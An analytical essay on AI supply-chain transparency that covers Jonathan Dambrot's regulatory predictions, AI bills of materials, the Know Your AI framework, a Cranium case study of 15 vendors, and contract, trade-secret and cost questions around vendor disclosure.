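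These remarks come from a podcast episode that Category Visionaries' *Jonathan Dambrot, CEO and Founder at Cranium* (2023) dates to 14 November 2023. Dambrot probably recorded it some weeks earlier, since he expected more executive orders on AI within about a month and President Biden signed a major one on 30 October. Front Lines, the podcast's producer, republished the remarks, including this prediction, on 25 January 2025 in Brett's *Cranium's Guide to Navigating Regulatory Uncertainty While Building a Tech Company* (2025), which described the episode as recent. President Trump had revoked Biden's order five days before. The article's closing lessons, about turning regulatory complexity into a competitive advantage, are Brett's, not Dambrot's.

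Dambrot was largely right about the patchwork of state laws. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024. In 2025 Texas passed one aimed mostly at deliberate misuse, and California passed one on safety at the developers of the most powerful models. These laws differ in whom they cover and what they require. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the White House evidently saw a patchwork too. Dambrot stands to gain from a patchwork, because a company that faces many sets of rules has more reason to buy software that keeps track of them.

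He was right about the Indian government's position at the time. It had told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI. But "no regulation" turned out to be too simple a description. In March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable models to the public, then dropped the requirement within weeks. Its November 2025 guidelines again relied mainly on existing laws.

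His suggestion that companies will build where the rules are lightest is weaker, at least for those that want European customers. Under Article 2, a developer that trains a credit-scoring model in Bangalore and sells it to banks in France has the same duties as a competitor in Paris.

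## Asking vendors to disclose the AI they use

A French bank that buys its credit-scoring model from a supplier in Bangalore has to answer for a system it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. Dambrot thinks such buyers should know which models their suppliers use, where those models come from and how they behave. This includes AI that suppliers use in their own work as well as AI they sell. For example, the bank's outsourced call centre might summarise complaints with a language model the bank has never heard of. In a joint announcement, Cranium and Supply Wisdom (2025) quoted Dambrot as saying that a company without this knowledge is "exposed".

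Dambrot's company, Cranium, earns money by addressing this concern. Its sales sheet (Cranium, 2026) lists limited transparency from AI suppliers as a problem and offers automatic inventories as part of the solution. But organisations that don't sell such software have noticed the same problem. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that vendors leave AI-specific risks unreported, including leaks of training data, and that many healthcare organisations lack a complete, current list of their vendors.

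The origin of models has also become a political question in the United States. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026), two committee chairmen opened an investigation in April 2026 into the security risks of adopting Chinese-developed models. A bank that wanted to know whether it used any would have to ask its vendors, because a vendor can build a product on one without saying so.

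### Know Your AI

Supply Wisdom sells companies information about risks at their suppliers. In July 2025 it and Cranium announced Know Your AI, a framework and software for vetting AI systems that a company has built or bought. It was meant to trace where models and their training data came from, test the systems by attacking them, monitor them continuously and send alerts about vendors. The two companies planned to release it in the last quarter of 2025 and more widely in early 2026.

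They modelled it on "Know Your Customer", the checks banks make on their customers. An American bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and regulators can punish a bank that doesn't. The customer usually proves these details with a government-issued document, and anyone who refuses to give them doesn't get an account.

A company has little power to make a software vendor disclose the AI it uses. Usually no law requires the vendor to answer, and no government issues identity documents for AI models that the company could check. The company can refuse to buy, which may persuade a small vendor that needs the sale, but not a large one whose product the company can't do without.

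The EU AI Act gives vendors' customers a little help. In *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson note that the Act requires technical documentation on matters such as training data and testing, but not an AI bill of materials (AI BOM) of the kind Cranium's software draws up. They say the Act reflects a growing expectation that companies understand what their systems contain. But providers prepare the documentation mainly for the authorities. The Act also generally requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build products on them, but not to those companies' customers.

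Congress has discussed disclosure without requiring it. Dambrot testified before the House cybersecurity subcommittee at a hearing on 12 June 2025 (listed in House Committee on Homeland Security, *Security to Model*, 2025). At the same hearing, Kiran Chinnagangannagari of the security company Securin proposed a label for AI like the ingredient lists on food and drugs (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Microsoft, Securin, and More Cyber Leaders Testify on Using AI*, 2025). Eighteen months earlier, Ian Swanson, who ran the AI security company Protect AI, had argued to the subcommittee that makers and users of AI should have to create bills of materials for their machine-learning systems (Swanson 2023). Like Dambrot, both men came from companies that stood to gain from disclosure, and Chinnagangannagari said Securin was already working on such a label.

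The proposed READ AI Models Act would direct NIST to run a pilot programme on documenting AI models, including standard templates. The House Science Committee backed the bill 35 to 0. The templates would be voluntary, so a vendor could decline to fill one in.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

The AI BOM grew out of the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. According to slides from the University of Oxford (2026), a buyer can consult such a list before choosing an AI product and, after an attack, use it to quickly identify which weaknesses came from a supplier.

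Friedman led work on software bills of materials in the US government, so he has reason to favour extending them to AI. He and Leiserson want the full software list plus details of every model and dataset, including its name, version, licence, supplier, original creator and, where possible, a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file.

Suppose the bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a small vendor, which built it on another company's language model. A shortened AI BOM might look like this:

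| Component | What the vendor records | What the vendor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Name and June 2026 version; developer; commercial licence; rented through a cloud service | Origin of the training data; hash |
| Data for adapting the model | 40,000 customer chats from 2023–25; contains personal data; hash | Whether an earlier contractor removed any chats |
| Documents the chatbot consults | The bank's help pages, copied on 1 September 2026; hash | Nothing significant |
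| Other software | Search library, version 2.4; link to the bank's account system | Nothing significant |

If somebody discovers a flaw in version 2.4 of the search library, the bank can check the inventory and call the affected vendor the same day, instead of writing to every vendor and waiting for replies. The inventory also shows that the chatbot can reach customers' accounts, which the vendor may not have emphasised when selling it.

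The vendor can't calculate a hash of the language model because it reaches the model over the internet and never holds the file. Without a hash, it has to trust the developer not to change the model while keeping the same name and version number.

However, the bank couldn't learn from this inventory whether the chatbot gives correct answers. Even if Air Canada had had a perfect AI BOM that listed its bereavement page, its chatbot could still have contradicted the page. Similarly, an entry for a filter meant to stop the chatbot from revealing account details wouldn't prove that the filter works. Friedman and Leiserson accept this limit and add that AI agents make it worse, because an agent may pick its tools while it works and disappear when the task is finished. They also leave security controls off their basic list, because companies haven't agreed on how to describe them.

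An AI BOM therefore lists which models a vendor uses and gives some information about where they came from. The bank has to test the chatbot to find out how it behaves. Before buying, the bank could ask the chatbot 500 questions with known answers, then repeat them after each update. Know Your AI was meant to include testing, which makes it more ambitious than an inventory. But a buyer needs permission to test a vendor's system by attacking it, so it still depends on the vendor's cooperation.

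### A financial firm and its 15 vendors

Cranium has published one example of vendors cooperating, an undated case study titled *How a leading Global Financial Services organization exposed critical AI vulnerabilities*. In it, an unnamed firm asked 15 vendors for AI BOMs. The vendors used CodeSensor, Cranium's inventory tool, and found 54 models, 229 technologies and 57 vulnerabilities.

The 54 models come to between three and four per vendor, so a buyer that assumes each vendor uses only one would miss most of them. The case study doesn't give the firm's own count from before the exercise, so CodeSensor may have found only a few models that staff didn't already know about.

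The number of vulnerabilities is harder to interpret, because Cranium's case study first attributes the 57 vulnerabilities to CodeSensor and later to attack tests on the vendors' models in a product called AI Arena. An inventory tool like CodeSensor would normally find things like outdated software libraries, while attack tests find ways to make a model misbehave. It is more likely that somebody used the same number twice than that both methods found exactly 57 vulnerabilities.

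Cranium also doesn't say how severe the vulnerabilities were. The 57 across 15 companies could be anything from outdated libraries, which would be routine, to ways of extracting customer records, which would be an emergency. The only one it describes was in a sentiment analysis model, which was open to "inference attacks, risking predictive accuracy". Inference attacks normally extract information about a model or its training data without making its predictions worse, so the writer may have confused them with evasion attacks, which cause wrong predictions.

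Cranium recommended sensible defences for this model, including stricter access controls and limits on how many queries a user can send. It doesn't report whether the vendor adopted them, how many of the 57 vulnerabilities anyone fixed, or whether a second round of tests found fewer.

Each vendor also attested to its own compliance with a starter version of the NIST framework and received an AI Card, which Cranium calls a "digital passport". Unlike passport applicants, whose identities a government checks, these vendors vouched for themselves. The comparison with banks has the same gap.

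The case study is reasonable evidence that a large financial firm can get vendors to list their AI, but poor evidence that a smaller buyer could. Few vendors want to lose a customer as large as this firm, and Cranium doesn't say how the firm chose the 15 or whether others refused. The case study also gives no evidence that the firm or its customers ended up safer.

### Putting disclosure in the contract

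A buyer can write the missing obligation into the contract. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, published by the American law firm Foley in July 2026, explains how a manufacturer might do this. Its example is an AI tool that inspects products on a production line and starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. Somebody may have corrupted the training data, the vendor may have added a faulty component, or the model may have become less accurate over time. Without records of what changed, the manufacturer can't tell which happened or who should pay.

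Foley's terms would suit the bank's chatbot too. The contract would specify what the AI BOM must contain and require a history of the model's origin, training, testing and known limitations. The vendor would update both whenever it retrained the model or replaced a component, and would warn the bank before an important change reached customers. It would vouch for the accuracy of its records, report compromised components, and submit to an audit if false records contributed to a failure. It would also have to demand the same information from its own suppliers. Finally, Foley recommends that the buyer use the documents when choosing products and investigating incidents.

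The advance warning may be the most useful of these terms for the bank. A chatbot that passed all 500 questions in September can fail some of them in October because the model's developer has released a new version. With a week's notice, the bank can repeat the test on the new version before customers use it.

Foley also warns that a vendor's own attestation may not be reliable enough for a major lawsuit or a regulator's examination. The AI Cards in Cranium's case study have this weakness, and a buyer that expects to rely on a card in court should pay for an independent check.

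### Trade secrets

The most obvious objection to disclosure is that vendors have legitimate secrets. A developer that spent years assembling its training data doesn't want competitors to learn what is in it. Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest developers treat their training data, and the earlier models they built on, as trade secrets, so the entries on data origin will often be blank for the most widely used models.

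Friedman and Leiserson reply that the vendor should record each blank as a "known unknown" instead of leaving the entry out. This helps a bank comparing two chatbots if only one has a documented model, but it helps less if every leading model has the same blanks, because the bank can't do much about them. They hope that conspicuous gaps in a standard form will gradually shift the norm towards openness, especially if buyers push for it.

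The bank could also ask a narrower question. A European company, for example, may only need to know that a developer collected its training data under privacy rules the company can accept. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that the developer could attest to this or let a third party assess it, without revealing the data's sources.

Foley suggests other solutions. The vendor could put the information in escrow, where a neutral party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions, such as after a serious incident. An outside reviewer could examine the system and report on its security. Or the vendor could show the most sensitive details to a few people at the bank under a strict confidentiality agreement.

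These arrangements work well for secrets that the vendor has, such as how it adapted the language model. They don't help with the underlying model's training data, because the chatbot vendor has never seen it and can't put it in escrow. Foley suggests making the vendor demand the same disclosure from its own suppliers, but a small chatbot company is unlikely to change a large developer's terms. For the most widely used models, disclosure will probably depend on the developers' choices or on regulation, whatever the bank writes into its contract.

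### Cost

The other main objection is that the paperwork costs money, and the lack of a standard makes it cost more. In 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published 48 "minimum elements" for an AI BOM but said that none was mandatory. Foley calls the standards "nascent". A vendor with 200 customers could therefore receive 200 different forms for much the same information, and each customer would have to interpret inventories in different formats.

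Friedman and Leiserson oppose requiring AI bills of materials (AI BOMs) before there is agreement on what goes in them. They would first require vendors to keep their own inventory and promptly work out whether a new threat affects them, without having to hand the inventory over. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of custom software and the outside components in it. Meanwhile, vendors, buyers and others would agree on the minimum contents of an AI BOM. Their memo's model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle those contents and another 180 days to write them into procurement rules, about two years in all.

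In the first stage, customers have to take the vendor's word that its inventory exists and is any good. Friedman and Leiserson would rely partly on contract law and penalties for false claims to keep vendors honest. That is a reasonable compromise for a couple of years, but a buyer with a sensitive system should ask to see the inventory now.

Cranium uses automation to address the cost. An unnamed user in its case study reported setting up CodeSensor and producing an AI BOM in 30 minutes without help. This is believable for software that a vendor wrote itself, since a program can read the code. But a program can't discover where a rented model's training data came from if the model's developer won't disclose it.

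The buyer also needs someone to read the disclosures. Dambrot's old KPMG client could assess only a small fraction of its suppliers each year, and 20,000 unread inventories would not have made it much safer. It makes more sense to ask only vendors whose AI handles sensitive data or affects customers for a full inventory, advance notice of changes and permission to test. If a company uses AI to schedule the office cleaning, the bank could simply ask whether any of its own data goes into the model.
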